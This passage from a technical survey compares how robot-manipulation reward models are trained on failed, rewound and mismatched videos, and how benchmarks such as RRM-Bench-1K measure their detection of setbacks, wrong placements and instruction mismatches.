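Choosing a peak made almost no difference for parcels, where only one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake. It reduced the error by 45% for bottles, where 25 of 120 recordings contained one. REMORA's advantage over SARM was small on the bottle task, and SARM ordered the frames more accurately (rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959). The reference values in this test come from the same formula as the training targets, so a low error shows agreement with that formula, not necessarily with the true state of the task. Wang and colleagues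 did not use the scores to train a robot.

### The cost of annotation

| Method | What people mark | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| UR-VC | Nothing | None |
| SARM | Start and end of each stage | 700 of T-shirt folding |
| REMORA | Stages and mistakes | 3,156 of two tasks |
| Event2Reward | Events and the moments to compare | About 100,000 inspected, 72,592 kept |

SARM and REMORA need new annotations for every task. Event2Reward required far more work at the start. Nie and colleagues had people independently annotate every recording they kept, had GPT-5.6 Sol annotate the recordings too, and sent disagreements to another reviewer. On one group of 8,146 recordings, GPT-5.6 Sol's label for the main event type matched the one the human annotators chose 87.6% of the time. Adapting the finished model to a new real-robot task took five flawed attempts, which needed about a minute of annotation in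 total, and five successful attempts, which needed no event labels.

*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SARM, reduces the work by using stages that many tasks share. Its network learned from 66 hours of video segments to recognise 21 basic actions, such as pulling and pouring. People also annotated about 100 of the robot's attempts before it began to improve through practice. On ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 80% lower than that of the strongest alternatives.

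The model learns to predict −(T − t)/T, which equals t/T − 1. Identifying the action may help it interpret the scene, but this target still rises at every frame, whether or not the task advances. To keep the model from merely tracking time, the researchers add rewound frames to its input.

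## Teaching the model with failed and mismatched videos

Rewinding videos is one of several ways to show a reward model failures when the available data contains few of them. Large public robot datasets consist mostly of successes because laboratories collect them mainly for imitation, and a robot shouldn't learn to copy mistakes. Robots often fail during collection, but researchers usually discard those recordings.

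A model trained only on successful videos doesn't learn to tell success from near success. In every training video, a cup that gets close to the shelf is on it a moment later, so the model learns to give high scores to cups near shelves. The labels barely distinguish a cup on the shelf from one hovering just above it or slipping out of the gripper.

### Playing a success backwards

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) turn videos of successful demonstrations into videos of failures. They cut a demonstration of T frames after a random frame i and append the k frames before frame i in reverse order. Each frame t up to frame i is labelled t/T, and the t-th rewound frame is labelled (i − t)/T. For a clean six-frame demonstration of the cup task with i = 4 and k = 2, the model receives frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, with the labels 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33. In the edited video,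 the robot seems to lift the cup and then lose it.

For a score R, this part of the training minimises

Σ (R(o₁, …, o_t) − t/T)² + Σ (R(o₁, …, o_i, o_{i−1}, …, o_{i−t}) − (i − t)/T)²,

where the first sum covers the forward frames and the second covers the rewound ones. The sixth frame of the example now has the same label as the second, so counting frames no longer gives the right answer.

ReWiND also puts a position marker on only the first frame. The network needs some information about order to distinguish pushing from pulling, but if every frame had a marker, it could predict progress from the markers alone.

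The researchers also pair instructions with videos of other tasks and label them 0 throughout, so that the score depends on the instruction. Otherwise the network could give a high score to any competent movement. It can still be hard to tell from the score whether a task is finished, because the range of scores varies between new tasks, so a fixed threshold doesn't work. In the experiments, a person judged success.

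### Changing the instruction or cutting the video short

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) keeps the frames in their natural order and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a success if that was the task, a partial success if the task was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the task was to clean the pot.

Their models, also called RoboReward, grade the end of an attempt from 1 to 5:

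| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Everything in the instruction holds |

Lee and colleagues chose grades because people assign them more consistently than continuous scores, and simulated robots learned about equally fast from either. To produce instructions for the lower grades, they use two language models:

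1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second of a successful video and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans a different way of falling short for each grade from 1 to 4.
3. Qwen3-4B, a small text model, writes an instruction for each grade.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and grades against the video. If they don't fit, the process starts again.

If the video shows a cup on the upper shelf, the instruction "put the cup on the lower shelf" might get a 3, because the main spatial relation is wrong. "Put the cup on the upper shelf with its handle to the left" might get a 4, because orientation is a minor requirement.

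The researchers also cut successful videos short at several points and keep the original instruction. A video that ends with a cup in mid-air becomes an example of partial progress.

Most of the source videos come from Open X-Embodiment, with at most 1,200 from each of its datasets. The rest come from RoboArena, which includes real failures. People at several sites test robot policies for RoboArena and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The finished collection has 45,072 training examples and 2,831 test examples, and a person checked every test example.

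### RoboReward against larger models

Lee and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on these examples and compared them with 20 general-purpose models. The table gives the mean error in grades for some of them.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
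| Qwen3-VL-8B, without this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, without this training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error, but general models have since caught up. Memmel and colleagues measured an error of 0.63 for GPT-5.5 with a direct prompt. RoboReward 8B's error also varied between sets of videos. It was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos but 1.20 on a set of household tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash's error was 0.10.

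The benchmark also favours models trained on this kind of data, because in 22 of its 23 equally weighted groups, the low-graded examples were made by the same rewriting and cutting as the training data. The exception is RoboArena, which supplies 1,000 of the test videos but counts as only one group. Training reduced the 8B model's error by 0.227 on the whole benchmark, but by only 0.079 on RoboArena.

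GPT-5 mini's second place is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It planned and checked the artificial failures, and the people who verified them could read its explanations. This may have helped it finish ahead of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Lee and colleagues then retrained the 4B model with parts of the data removed.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
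| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

When trained without artificial failures, the model did worse than it had before any training (1.032). Every Open X-Embodiment example in that training set had a grade of 5, so the model probably learned to give high grades to anything that resembled those videos. This is the study's clearest evidence that training only on successes does harm.

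Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures alone are too narrow, since they all come from one type of robot. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because RoboArena is the only group in the benchmark that contains real failures. The artificial failures made almost no difference there.

### Comparing whole attempts

Rewound and shortened videos are easy to label because the researchers know how they made them. For a real failure, someone would have to decide how much progress each frame shows. Robometer avoids this by comparing attempts. An expert demonstration should rank above a failed attempt at the same task, however the individual frames are scored.

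Liang and colleagues built Robometer on Qwen3-VL-4B. During training, the model receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The equal lengths prevent it from using duration as a sign of quality. A progress token, a learned symbol that gathers information for the score, follows each frame of the first video, and a preference token follows both videos. Each token can use only what precedes it, so a progress token can use the instruction and the frames so far, while the preference token can use both videos.

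Small networks turn these tokens into predictions, and training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ.

L_pref is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the better video. L_prog measures the error in the progress score, with t/T as the label for successful demonstrations. It skips failed attempts, which have no such labels. L_succ trains a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether the task is complete and leaves out the ambiguous frames just before completion.

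The model predicts progress as probabilities for ten ranges (bins) between 0 and 1. Training splits each label between the two nearest bin centres. If a label lies a quarter of the way from one centre to the next, the target is 75% for the nearer bin and 25% for the other. The final score is the average of the centres, weighted by their probabilities. If the model puts half the probability near 0.2 and half near 0.8, the score is 0.5. REMORA avoids this problem by choosing one peak.

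The pairs of videos come from three sources:

- A better and a worse attempt at the same task, such as a demonstration and a failure.
- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The other video gets a progress label of 0. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so that the model can't choose by the look of the laboratory.
- A demonstration and a rewound version of it, whose progress labels fall during the reversed part.

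The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. About 140,000 of the trajectories come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. The real trajectories needed cleaning. In one collection, where robots had practised on their own, many tasks were impossible or had already begun in the first frame, and automatic filtering removed 45% of the recordings.

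Comparisons can also use recordings that end at unpredictable times. Their t/T values would be unreliable, but the recordings can still be ranked above or below another video.

### What the comparisons added

Liang and colleagues first trained Robometer on progress labels alone, then added comparisons, then failed recordings. They tested each version on real attempts from three universities, in scenes absent from the training data. They ran a separate, smaller experiment on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks. The gap in the table is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

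| Training | Real attempts, tau | Real attempts, gap | LIBERO-90, tau | LIBERO-90, gap | LIBERO-90, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| With comparisons | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

If no scores tied, the tau values for real attempts mean the model ordered about 65%, 75% and 82% of the pairs correctly. VOC barely shows this improvement. On LIBERO-90, the version without comparisons already had a VOC of 0.96, although its final scores for successes and failures were only 0.11 apart.

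In use, Robometer normally receives one video and makes no comparison, but training on comparisons still improves its progress score because the same underlying network produces both outputs. Letting the model use both videos at once also helped. When Liang and colleagues instead scored each video separately and used the Bradley–Terry loss, tau fell from 0.643 to 0.325.

The result on LIBERO-90 is probably too favourable, because the researchers made the failures the same way for both the training and the test tasks, by replaying demonstrations with random noise added to the robot's actions. Robots also fail in other ways, such as by picking up the wrong cup.

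Other reward models did worse on the real attempts:

| Model | Reward training data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | RBM-1M | 0.643 |
| Robometer | RoboReward's data | 0.552 |
| RoboReward 4B | RoboReward's data | 0.502 |
| RoboReward 8B | RoboReward's data | 0.465 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | Its own | 0.453 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | None | 0.199 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 0.128 |
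| ReWiND | RBM-1M | 0.014 |

TOPReward's VOC in this test was 0.40. The VOC of 0.80 and tau of 0.45 given for it earlier are Robo-Dopamine's results.

The fairest comparison is between RoboReward 4B and the version of Robometer trained on the same data, because both start from Qwen3-VL-4B. Robometer's training method raised tau by 0.05, and the larger dataset raised it by another 0.09. Even in this comparison, RoboReward was at a disadvantage because it was trained on whole videos but graded single frames. Robo-Dopamine was also at a disadvantage because it ran without the goal image it was designed to use.

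ReWiND's poor result shows that rewinding isn't enough by itself. ReWiND was designed to learn from a few demonstrations recorded where the robot will work, and it doesn't use a large VLM. A bigger version trained with comparisons and failures did no better in unfamiliar scenes.

### Real falls and wrong destinations

Like TimeRewarder's reversed pairs, a rewound video shows the gripper carrying the cup down rather than dropping it. A dropped cup moves much faster and may roll away or break. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound sequences are physically implausible, but argue that this is harmless because the model won't encounter them in use. However, the model will encounter real falls, and rewinding gives it no examples of them.

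Even so, rewinding contributed more to Robometer than any other kind of pair. Tau on the real attempts fell from 0.643 to 0.480 without rewinding, to 0.560 without pairs of different tasks, and to 0.585 without pairs of better and worse attempts. This may be because failed recordings affect only the comparison, whereas rewound videos have labels that mark where the progress score should fall.

In one selected recording, Robometer's score rose as a robot carried a marker towards a pen holder and fell sharply when the robot dropped it, while RoboReward's score stayed high. Robometer had also trained on simulated failures, so rewinding may not explain the difference.

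Shortened videos have a different weakness because they show a competent robot stopping too soon rather than one that fumbles and fails. Their length could also teach a model to associate short videos with failure.

Some mismatched instructions teach a model more than others. If the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf and the video shows a robot folding a towel, the model can detect the mismatch just by recognising the objects. If the robot puts the cup on the wrong shelf, only the cup's location is wrong. Robometer chose the right video in 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks, but in only 82.5% of pairs showing attempts of different quality. Success on mismatched tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect a near miss.

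RoboReward's grades of 3 and 4 target near misses. Lee and colleagues show why these grades are needed with a video of a robot trying to put a toy monkey on a towel. The robot was still holding the monkey above the towel at the end, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In the model's description of the video, the robot had placed the toy on the towel. Rewriting instructions can produce many examples of a wrong object or destination, but the robot's movements are still those of a skilled operator.

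### Simulating the failure itself

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *DenseReward* that reward models need videos in which something actually goes wrong. They divide pick-and-place tasks into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturb a simulated robot at a chosen point. Shifting the grasp target makes the gripper miss the object. Rotating the gripper during transport makes it drop the object. Turning off collision avoidance makes the arm hit the table or the object, and in some episodes the robot then finds a clear path and completes the task.

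The progress labels rise until the failure and then decline. If the robot recovers from a collision, they rise again. The simulator supplies the timing of each phase, so nobody has to annotate the videos. The new method produced 12,000 of the full dataset's 27,000 episodes.

Fang and colleagues also add small random movements to some successful attempts and reduce the scores of those attempts, so the labels depend on how the arm moves as well as on the state of the task. An attempt that puts a cup in the right place can therefore score lower because the arm shook on the way.

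Fang and colleagues measured the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, using labels from their own dataset.

| Model | All test data | DROID (real robots) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.259 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.230 | 0.484 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, without reward training | 0.289 | 0.532 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.521 |

DenseReward also starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, so its training clearly made a difference. But it is the only model here that learned this scale, so another model could rank every frame correctly and still have a large error because it scores a grasp as 0.5 instead of 0.3. On real robots, DenseReward's error was more than three times its overall error. That is about the error a model would get by always answering 0.5 if the labels were spread evenly.

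World models, which generate video of what might happen next, can make failure videos that look more like real recordings. *FailureGen* (2026) transfers the motion from a recorded failure into other suitable scenes and labels each generated video by what happens in it, since the same motion may not fail in every scene. In tests on two-armed industrial tasks and part of another failure dataset, the generated videos helped models recognise failures in real recordings.

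### Where reward models and people disagree

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judgments of real robots. They tested ReWiND trained on Open X-Embodiment, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine with a picture of the finished task. The recordings came from 723 RoboArena tasks, each with two to six attempts. They checked whether each model ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the human evaluator, using every pair that the evaluator had scored differently.

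The models agreed with people on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking and placing, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to about 60 to 65% for turning objects and pouring, and to 52 to 62% for using tools.

The over-rewarded behaviour included unsafe contact, clumsy execution and shortcuts that only looked like completion. In one video, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup. Some landed outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

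These are two kinds of error. The spilled nuts are part of the task state, so a good progress score should reflect them. A collision may leave the task state unchanged, so a score that measures only progress would not reflect it unless the instruction forbids collisions, as it does here.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically reward bad behaviour too highly, but their evidence for this comes from selected videos. Their percentages don't show it directly, because scoring good attempts too low would produce the same disagreements. The researchers also ranked attempts by summing their frame scores, which can favour a slow attempt over a quick success if the slow one has more frames.

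They then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of common mistakes hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where mistakes are easy to see. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed a score for every frame of the failed attempt, which improved accuracy by about 10%. In one example, after these scores were added, GVL's score dropped when the robot let go of a whiteboard wiper.

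Tian and colleagues generated those frame scores with GVL instead of having a person write them. They had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example.

A few real failures can evidently help, but these examples came from the same tasks used for testing, so the benefit could be smaller on new tasks. The hardest categories were also small, with 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool-use tasks. The study did not include RoboReward or Robometer, which were both trained on real failures, some from RoboArena itself.

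## Tests that separate task state from time, motion and appearance

In a typical demonstration, time passes, the arm moves purposefully, the scene starts to look finished and the task state advances, all at the same time. A score that tracks any one of these will look right. To find out which one a model tracks, researchers need recordings in which these signals diverge, such as one of a robot that wipes a table but leaves the stain behind.

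For their 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues collected such recordings in a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K and tested 27 evaluators on it. Nineteen are versions of 14 specialised methods, seven are general-purpose VLMs, and one is Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

The 1,117 videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. They come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs policies on standard tasks with real robots, so nobody staged or simulated the failures. There are far fewer attempts than videos, because up to three cameras filmed each attempt and each view counts as a separate video. A recording paired with a narrower instruction also counts separately.

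### Four ways to mislead a score

The benchmark contains four groups of contrasting videos.

| Contrast | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion but doesn't water the plant | Score it below an attempt that waters the plant |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below an attempt that uses the right basket |
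| Achievement later lost | The robot puts a book back on a shelf, then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Hidden decisive view | The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the wrist camera shows only the drawer front | Report that the evidence is insufficient, or become less certain |

The survey plots the scores of nine models for each example. After the failed watering, the scores of six models stayed the same or rose. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the maximum score for the wrong basket, and only the score from VLAC-Cut, a model trained on recordings with failures and recoveries, ended near zero. When the shelf fell, five models' scores dropped to 0.05 or below, but VLAC-Cut's ended higher than before. These are selected examples, but they show that a model can handle one kind of error well and another badly.

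### Measuring falls

To label the videos, the researchers listed the conditions that earn credit in each task and decided which must last. For example, a book has to stay on the shelf, but some required actions keep their credit after the robot moves on. Models proposed events such as completions and drops, and people checked each event against the video and added any the models had missed. A program then used the events to calculate a task-state score for every moment.

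The main test compares the task state at points one second apart. The state changed in 17,381 of these steps, rising in 15,679 and falling in 1,702. A model passes a step if its score moves in the same direction as the state. A model whose score always rose would pass about 90% of these steps, so accuracy on the falls is more informative than overall accuracy.

Precision P is the share of a model's predicted falls that are real, and recall R is the share of real falls that it predicts. Falling F1 combines them:

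F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Falling F1 is 1 for a model that predicts every fall without a false alarm, and low if either precision or recall is low. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 0.244, so its falling F1 was 2 × 0.736 × 0.244 / 0.980 = 0.366. A program that ignored the video and called every step a fall would have a precision of 0.098 and a recall of 1, which gives a falling F1 of 0.18, so a model that scores near 0.18 does no better than this program.

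The table shows single-camera results for some of the models. The general-purpose VLMs, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored all the frames of a video together. Flora-Rewarder is a 27-billion-parameter model that grades attempts from 1 to 5.

| Model | VOC | Kendall's tau | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed-time baseline | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
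| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.153 | 0.507 | 0.235 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.683 | 0.196 | 0.146 | 0.492 | 0.225 |
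| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |

No model came close to detecting falls reliably. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the highest F1 score for falling in this setting, missed three-quarters of the falls.

The elapsed-time baseline never predicts a fall, so it has a perfect VOC and a falling F1 of zero. RoboReward showed a milder form of this pattern, with one of the highest VOCs among the specialised models and the lowest falling F1, mainly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Its score stayed the same in 73% of the steps. Most specialised models instead predicted too many falls. The median model predicted a fall in a quarter of the steps where the task state rose, and TOPReward did so in 44%.

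VOC is a poor indicator of whether a model detects setbacks. In 52 of the 153 possible pairs of specialised evaluators, the one with the higher VOC had the lower falling F1. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.38 for the specialised evaluators and 0.71 for the seven general-purpose VLMs.

Some of the low scores may also reflect how the survey ran the models. Robometer received eight frames from each video, and the researchers interpolated its scores between them. In a typical video of about 15 seconds, that is about one frame every two seconds, so a quick drop and recovery could fall between frames. When Robometer supplies rewards to a robot, it makes a new prediction for every frame, using a selection of the frames so far. The survey's result may understate how well Robometer detects brief setbacks in that setting.

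### Does the score follow time or task state?

Liang and colleagues separated elapsed time from task state using 131 attempts in which the task state fell at some point or never reached completion. For each attempt, they calculated how closely each evaluator's scores correlated with elapsed time and with task state. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the correlation with elapsed time was stronger on most attempts. It was stronger on 75% of attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

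This is fairly direct evidence that many models reward the passage of time, or something that accompanies it. But the median difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for every evaluator. Time and task state still rise together for much of an imperfect attempt, so a model's scores can correlate with both, and the percentages exaggerate the differences between evaluators.

Models can also give undeserved credit for motion. A second set of labels adds credit for every completed action, whether or not it had the right effect. In 922 steps, these action labels rose but the task state didn't. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, each comparing two frames at a time, predicted a rise 9 to 10 percentage points more often in these steps than in steps where neither set of labels changed. Flora-Rewarder, SOLE-R1 and VLAC-Cut showed no such increase, but this doesn't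 show that they can recognise an action without an effect, because they predicted rises so often. For example, VLAC-Cut predicted a rise in 72% of the steps where the task state fell.

### Drops and wrong placements

The falls have very different causes.

| Cause | Falling steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a failed attempt at a step of the task | 863 | 50.7% |
| A drop or a failed release | 704 | 41.4% |
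| The loss of something already achieved | 66 | 3.9% |
| A placement at the wrong destination | 54 | 3.2% |
| An action that had no effect | 15 | 0.9% |

A model that predicts a fall at random in 40% of all steps will detect about 40% of the falls from each cause. The researchers therefore compared each model's recall for a given cause with how often it predicted a fall overall.

By this measure, the general-purpose VLMs detected drops but not wrong placements. Their recall for drops and failed releases was 10 to 36 percentage points above their overall rate of predicting falls, but their recall for wrong placements was at most 4 points above it. When the VLMs scored all the frames together, they detected at most 6% of the wrong placements.

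Unlike a dropped object, which is visibly out of place whatever the instruction was, a product in the wrong basket can look just like a success. A model can detect the error only by checking the basket against the instruction. Robometer's recall on wrong placements was 19 points above its overall rate, perhaps because it was trained on videos with mismatched instructions, but no specialised model detected more than half of these errors.

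Lost achievements were easier to detect. Robometer's score fell in 55% of the steps where an achievement was lost, while RoboReward's fell in none. VLAC-Cut detected only 15% of these losses, although it had the best falling F1 of any specialised model using one camera.

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed VLAC-Cut to split a robot's recordings into progress, idling, failure and recovery, so that the useful parts can be added to the robot's training data. They argue that long tasks could be tested in more detail than they are in existing benchmarks, and they released their own benchmark, VPB, with the model. RRM-Bench-1K is the more independent test of VLAC-Cut because a different group built it.

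The falls in progress that best separate task state from time, motion and appearance are also the rarest. All 66 steps with a lost achievement come from seven attempts, so one or two unusual recordings could change a model's result considerably. The 15 steps in which an action had no effect are too few to compare models.

The largest category, which makes up half of the falls, depends on a labelling convention. Labelled progress rises while a robot tries to grasp something, then falls if the grasp fails. A more cautious model might not raise its score until the grasp succeeds. Its score would then stay the same when a grasp failed, and the test would count that as a miss. This category therefore partly measures whether a model follows the convention.

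### Ranking whole attempts

Many models that miss setbacks can still identify which attempt ended better. Liang and colleagues had attempts with different final outcomes for 28 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of cases and Flora-Rewarder did so in 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice.

They also ranked all the attempts by final score and kept the top 10%. With Robometer, every attempt they kept was fully complete. With RoboReward, 93% were, compared with 47% expected from a random selection. RoboReward is one of the best models for filtering recordings but the worst for detecting falls. The final score depends mostly on what the scene looks like at the end, so a model can miss a drop halfway through and still detect that the cup is on the shelf.

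The researchers counted a failed attempt as false credit when its final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. On 34 failures with a missing effect or a broken constraint, such as a wrong destination, the false-credit rate was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for the larger VLAC model. With only 34 failures, a 3-point difference is about one attempt, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss.

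TOPReward did badly on all of these measures. It had a false-credit rate of 56% and picked the most complete attempt only 38% of the time. But the survey used scores rescaled within each video, which hides the difference between successes and failures, so these results don't show how well TOPReward's raw score ranks attempts. Rescaling doesn't affect the falling F1, because it doesn't change whether a score rises or falls.

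### Two frames or the whole sequence

The survey tested each general-purpose VLM with two prompts. With the pair prompt, the model receives two frames one second apart and decides whether the second shows the task closer to or further from completion. With the sequence prompt, it receives one frame per second from the whole video, in order, and gives each a score from 0 to 100. The survey also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with GVL, which shuffles the frames, so that model has results for three prompts.

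| Prompt for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled frames (GVL) | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 |
| Pairs of frames | 0.287 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Full sequence in order | 0.688 | 0.196 | 0.305 |

The model's precision in detecting falling progress more than doubled when it received the full sequence instead of pairs, but its recall halved. Precision rose and recall fell for all seven VLMs. A robot monitor using the pair prompt would catch more setbacks but raise many false alarms, while alarms from the sequence prompt would usually be correct.

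One explanation is that a pair of frames draws attention to small changes, some of which don't matter to the task, while the full video encourages a smoother curve. But the prompts also allow different answers. The pair prompt makes the model choose between a rise and a fall, whereas the sequence prompt lets it give neighbouring frames the same score. The VLMs did this in 16 to 61% of the steps, and each unchanged score counted as a miss.

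Jev 1.14 provides some evidence that the answer format matters. Its score is a probability-weighted average over five levels, so it rarely stays exactly the same. Unlike the VLMs, Jev 1.14 had both higher precision and higher recall with the sequence prompt. But it is also a different kind of model, so the answer format may not explain the difference.

### When the camera misses the result

Of the 1,117 videos, 715 show enough to judge the task, 374 show only part of what is needed, and 28 show too little. The researchers tested the effect of a poor view by comparing it with a good view of the same attempt, using the same labels for both. They measured Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls.

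With the poorer view, Macro-F1 fell for 24 of 26 evaluators. The largest drop, 0.129, occurred for both the larger RynnValue model and GPT-6 Luna. In the drawer example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored the finished task 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera. A reward based on the wrist camera would have treated this success as a failure.

In 22 videos, nothing relevant to the task was visible. With the pair prompt, six of the seven VLMs still predicted that progress rose in 55 to 99% of the steps where the hidden task state changed. With the sequence prompt, their scores stayed almost constant. This is sensible when the video shows no evidence of the task state, but the direction test counts it as an error.

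The test gave the evaluators no way to report that they couldn't judge. The specialised models always return a score, and the pair prompt required the VLMs to choose the better-supported direction if they were unsure. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the VLMs would identify a useless view if the prompt let them decline.

More cameras helped some models considerably. On 205 recordings with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falling progress under the pair prompt rose from 0.348 to 0.514. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single image, didn't improve.

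### Swapping the instruction

A model that ignores the instruction can still get a high VOC on demonstrations, but swapped-instruction tests can detect this failure. With several tasks, the results form a grid of videos and instructions, and a good model's high scores fall mostly on the diagonal, where the video and instruction match.

Three groups have published such grids. Their results disagree, and each group's own method did well in its own test. Chen and colleagues used 20 tasks and measured the share of the total score on the diagonal, which would be 1/20 = 0.05 by chance. It was 0.420 for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.376 with the 32B model and 0.149 for Robometer. In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues found that Robometer had the clearest diagonal of the models they compared. Memmel and colleagues reported that D&A and the models trained on robot data separated matching from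 mismatched pairs, but the other training-free methods, including TOPReward, did not.

D&A and Robometer normalised their grids by dividing each score by the total for that instruction, so a diagonal value of 0.4 means that 40% of the reward for an instruction went to the right video. Chen and colleagues instead used Sinkhorn normalisation, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. This also removes any general preference for a particular video.

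Suppose a video of a robot shelving a cup scores 0.9 for the cup instruction and 0.3 for an instruction to fold a towel, while a video of towel folding scores 0.03 for the cup and 0.1 for the towel. Dividing each score by the total for its instruction gives an average of 0.61 for matching pairs of video and instruction. Sinkhorn normalisation gives 0.76. A robot told to fold the towel would still receive three times as much reward for shelving the cup as for folding the towel. Sinkhorn normalisation hides this problem, but it is useful for testing whether the instruction affects the score at all.

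The scale of the scores could matter even more. TOPReward returns a log probability, which is never positive, so it needs converting before anyone can calculate shares. Chen and colleagues ran a separate test on 150 successful videos, in which TOPReward's average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one. Exponentiating these averages gives probabilities of 0.19 and 0.006. Hu and colleagues used a fixed scale that maps −30 to 0 and 0 to 1, which would give 0.94 and 0.83 instead.

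The next table shows what the diagonal share would be in a grid of 20 tasks if all matching pairs had one score and all mismatched pairs had another. The second model is hypothetical and scores directly from 0 to 1.

| Model | Matching pairs | Mismatched pairs | Diagonal share on a 0–1 scale | Diagonal share after exponentiating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward's averages | −1.68 | −5.04 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
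| Invented model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

On the 0–1 scale, the invented model is far ahead of TOPReward, which is barely above chance. Exponentiating reverses the order. Both normalisations give the same shares here because all the mismatched scores are equal, so the conversion alone can determine which model appears to follow the instruction. This could explain much of the disagreement, but confirming it would require processing all the models' raw scores from the same videos in the same way.

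The task sets could also contribute. A grid is easier if its tasks involve different objects, and chance is 0.05 with 20 tasks but 0.07 with the 14 tasks of D&A-Bench. The D&A and Robometer results aren't independent, because both groups used Robometer's test set and the papers share four authors.

TOPReward evidently responds to the instruction, since its average score fell sharply when the instruction was wrong. The tests don't establish whether it responds more strongly than Robometer does. They also provide little evidence about instructions that are only slightly wrong, because most of the wrong instructions describe a different task.

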